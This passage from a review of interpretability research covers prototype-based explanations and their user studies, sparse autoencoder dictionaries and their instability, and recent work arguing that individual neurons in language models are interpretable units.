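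Davoodi and colleagues also found a likely reason for the poor resemblance. On seven animal classes, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with only one prototype per class, although the prototypes looked very unlike the regions matched to them. To classify a photo correctly, a model only needs to place it closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it is not very close to any of them.

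Newer methods try to make the match more visible. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people looked at pictures of a prototype and picked which of four regions in a new photo, if any, the model had matched to it. They were right only 69% of the time, though this was better than the 60% and 52% for two other methods, and guessing would have given at most 25%. Another problem is that one prototype can mix several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users mark such a prototype as inconsistent and split it. In a study, 54 people tried this on images of birds, cars and pets.

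### Comparisons with feature-based explanations

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, people studied examples and predicted the output for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how a change to the input would affect the output, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

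LIME, which lists the features that count most near a given input, raised accuracy on the census data by 11.25 percentage points. Prototypes raised it by 1.68 points, which was not significant. Over both kinds of data, prototypes lowered accuracy by 2.64 points in the forward tests, well within the margin of error, but raised it by a statistically significant 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests. LIME's gain in the counterfactual tests was 5.25 points, with a margin of error of about ten, so the data do not show that prototypes beat it even there. The comparison also did not isolate the form of the explanation, because the prototype explanations included up to six feature scores. Participants therefore saw something close to the Bayesian Case Model's pairing of an example with its important features.

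In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers which explanations they preferred for images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples except when judging the sentiment of a text, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words. But preference is a poor guide to usefulness, since Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test.

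Later studies, including Cau and Spano's loan experiment, have not found prototypes clearly better than other kinds of explanation. For text, *Proto-lm* (2023) compared the prototypes a language model had used with prototypes chosen at random, a control that many studies lack. Annotators predicted the model's classifications better with the prototypes it had used, so the content of the examples mattered and not just their presence. The study did not compare prototypes with highlighted words.

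How much an example helps probably depends on what the reader knows. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) notes that prototype methods often assume subject knowledge that non-experts lack. It also cites older research in which examples near the boundary between two classes were often more informative than those closest to the case in question. In the user study for *ProDG* (2026), which generates its prototypes artificially, people did well above chance on everyday images and worse on bird species, which look very similar. An ornithologist knows which part of a woodpecker to compare, much as a chess expert sees a position in a few chunks. HIVE used birds because most participants would not know them, so its results may underestimate what experts could do.

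### Parts of table rows

Resemblance is harder to see in a table than in a picture. A loan officer given a similar past application still has to compare it with the new one column by column. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) narrows the comparison by highlighting the features that are important in both the new row and its nearest prototype. It also uses feature importance to choose a more varied set of prototypes. On six datasets, this set reproduced the model's predictions as well as one chosen without feature importance, and sometimes better. These tests do not show whether readers benefit.

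In *Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026), Karolczak and Stefanowski go further and argue that whole rows are often the wrong unit. People recognize an object in a picture of a million pixels at once, but they have to read a row of 500 columns entry by entry, which soon exceeds their working memory. The paper recommends prototypical parts instead, each made of a few columns with limits on their values. In a model of house prices, one part might be "at least 250 m², at most 2 km from the centre, and built in 2020 or later", which a reader can take in as a single item, "luxury property". An odd combination, such as an applicant's ID number and the time of day in a model of financial risk, would reveal that the model relies on a shortcut.

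This is a position paper with no new experiments. It cites the survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues as evidence that people consistently prefer examples and understand them better, although that survey found an exception for text sentiment and asked about preference, not comprehension. The method is also barely developed. Image networks can form parts from neighbouring pixels, but the columns of a table have no natural neighbours and mix numbers with categories. There are also no standard tabular datasets with known concepts for checking the parts a network learns.

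The proposed unit also blurs the 2017 distinction between forms. Its three limits joined by "and" look like a rule from the alien experiments, and "luxury property" is a derived feature, just as "chair" is. The unit is a prototype because the network would classify a house by how close it is to that pattern. If the label is already familiar, it might avoid the delay that Lage and colleagues found with invented terms. Karolczak and Stefanowski call for experiments on how the size of an explanation affects people's accuracy and response time with tabular data.

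## Units found inside the model: dictionary features and neurons

An analyst can also start from the network's own parts, find a unit that matters, and then look for a name for it. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single hidden unit. In a language model, neurons are grouped in blocks called MLP layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A neuron is therefore part of the computation, but a person may not be able to tell what it does.

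Some early finds were encouraging, such as the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, but other neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

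The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activation across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, they mean "dog". If A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, they mean "apple". Concepts stored this way can interfere with each other, so "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the hypothesis is right, analysts should look for these patterns instead of treating single neurons as units. Like a CAV, each pattern is a direction in activation space, but nobody chooses its concept in advance.

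### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of such directions from many examples of the model's activations. It takes a list of activations x, computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the features' directions d:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrix W, the offsets b and c, and the directions. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has entries, so there are many ways to rebuild x. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* gives the standard loss, which favours rebuilding it from few features:

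loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose x is (3, 4), the offsets are zero, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A person or a language model then names the feature by reading the passages where it is most active, which amounts to explaining it by prototypes.

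Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which units were features and which were neurons scored the features much higher. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) reports that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted activations better for features than for neurons. These results helped move much of the field from neurons to dictionaries, although they came from a very small, single-layer model.

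### Different dictionaries for one model

Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder decides how many features are in its dictionary. According to Anthropic, a small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large one reveals more detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size yields a complete list of basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many features split into others. "Einstein", for example, became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information.

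The splitting need not be a problem for readers, who can take in "Einstein" as one item as easily as "CIA". But it undermines the claim that the features are the model's own units, because the analyst's choice of dictionary size partly determines whether Einstein is one unit or three. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units by other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

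Autoencoders of the same size can still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Many of those that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, so being able to name a feature is poor evidence that the model uses it. Autoencoders trained with the penalty above were more consistent across runs than a popular newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

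The disagreement between runs may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features which recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the text. The others have little effect and respond mostly to rare details of wording or spelling. These less stable features also tend to lie in the same regions of activation space from run to run, much as two people might draw different axes on the same plane. In that case the region is a property of the model, but a label on a single feature within it describes an arbitrary result of training the autoencoder.

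Another difficulty is that one direction may have several meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. A direction's effect at one strength therefore does not always predict its effect at another. Hewitt trained the vector for this purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary dictionary features behave this way.

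Even a feature with a consistent effect can have a misleading label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B in which a language model had labelled the features. One feature, labelled as mentions of coffee, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it changed the model's continuation of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral from "coffin" to "casket".

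The feature therefore affects the output, and only its label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they cannot say how common such errors are. Researchers usually check a label by testing how well another model can use it to predict the feature's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that such scores can be high even for random structure and do not establish what the feature causes. Some tests of whole dictionaries are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin advises against using two of the metrics in the standard test suite.

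### The return to neurons in 2026

If dictionaries improve on neurons, they should explain a model's behaviour with fewer units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they do not. The team compared circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the top units active and fixed the rest at their average activation. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

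faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the strength of the preference for the right verb, measured with only the circuit active, with no units active, or in the full model. If these values are 3.6, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.9. A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1, and circuits of dictionary features were no smaller at the same faithfulness. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of a whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Circuits built from that output were about 100 times as large.

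In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method identified 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

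Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination, and therefore that nothing was stored there. Almost none of the neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of them were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

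For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, counted separately because a neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these numbers depend on how one defines a single job and how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only these examples, without knowing the training history, might count two jobs instead of one.

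Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar view on theoretical grounds in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs the compression more than the neurons do. But in August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic, and dictionaries as a way to deal with this, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

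Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on every token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, but it does not show that each silenced neuron contributed nothing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable one component, later ones can partly compensate.

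Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes this test fairly easy, because a neuron that responds to "coff" would score well with the label "coffee" as long as words like "coffin" are rare. In a harder test, they silenced a neuron and replaced its activations with ones a model had predicted token by token from the description. In passages where the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing it. This result is stronger evidence because it links the description to what the neuron does in the model.

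These numbers depend on the texts that the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that people most need to understand.

### What a neuron adds

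A neuron can look polysemantic if we study only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John", but judged by its contribution, the neuron has a single function. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

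They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool for finding the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The 1% figure depends on how well the tool works. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noise can distort its calculations, and they propose an improved version.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and what they added. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore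 a practical option when there are no labelled examples for training a classifier or a CAV.

### The number of neurons

Even if each neuron is easy to understand, an explanation may need too many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group used Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. The same rise appeared in all four families of dense models, those without experts:

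| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also argues that Goodfire's figure is too low because it leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Counting this expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. The group has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used. It invited Goodfire to respond, but no reply appears under the post.

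The large numbers are a problem for explaining everything a model does. That is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which has shifted towards more immediate safety work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A single behaviour needs far fewer neurons, about 200 in the case of verb agreement. Even that is well above the limit of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended. Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons. In the Dallas example, the chunks that a reader takes in are again derived features, in this case groups of neurons such as "say a capital" that the researchers put together by hand.

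### Judge models and human readers

Most of the 2026 results measure loss, the effects of changing a unit, or the predictions of a judge model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, automatically described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and found the descriptions similar in quality to a human expert's, but they used automated metrics even for that comparison.

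Without the explanation, a judge model is less likely to succeed here than when it predicts a whole model's output, because it does not know which neuron is involved. But a description can work for a machine and not for a person, as "lack" did when Gemma offered it as a synonym for single-sentence answers. The 2023 rating is still the closest thing to a measure of human understanding, but it recorded whether an evaluator could make sense of a unit, not whether the unit helped anyone predict the model or make a decision.

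In the newer work, the researchers themselves make most of the human judgements, as when Arora's team chose 23 neurons out of 257. Cammarata studied neurons for many months before concluding that most have one main function, and a newcomer might count more functions per neuron.
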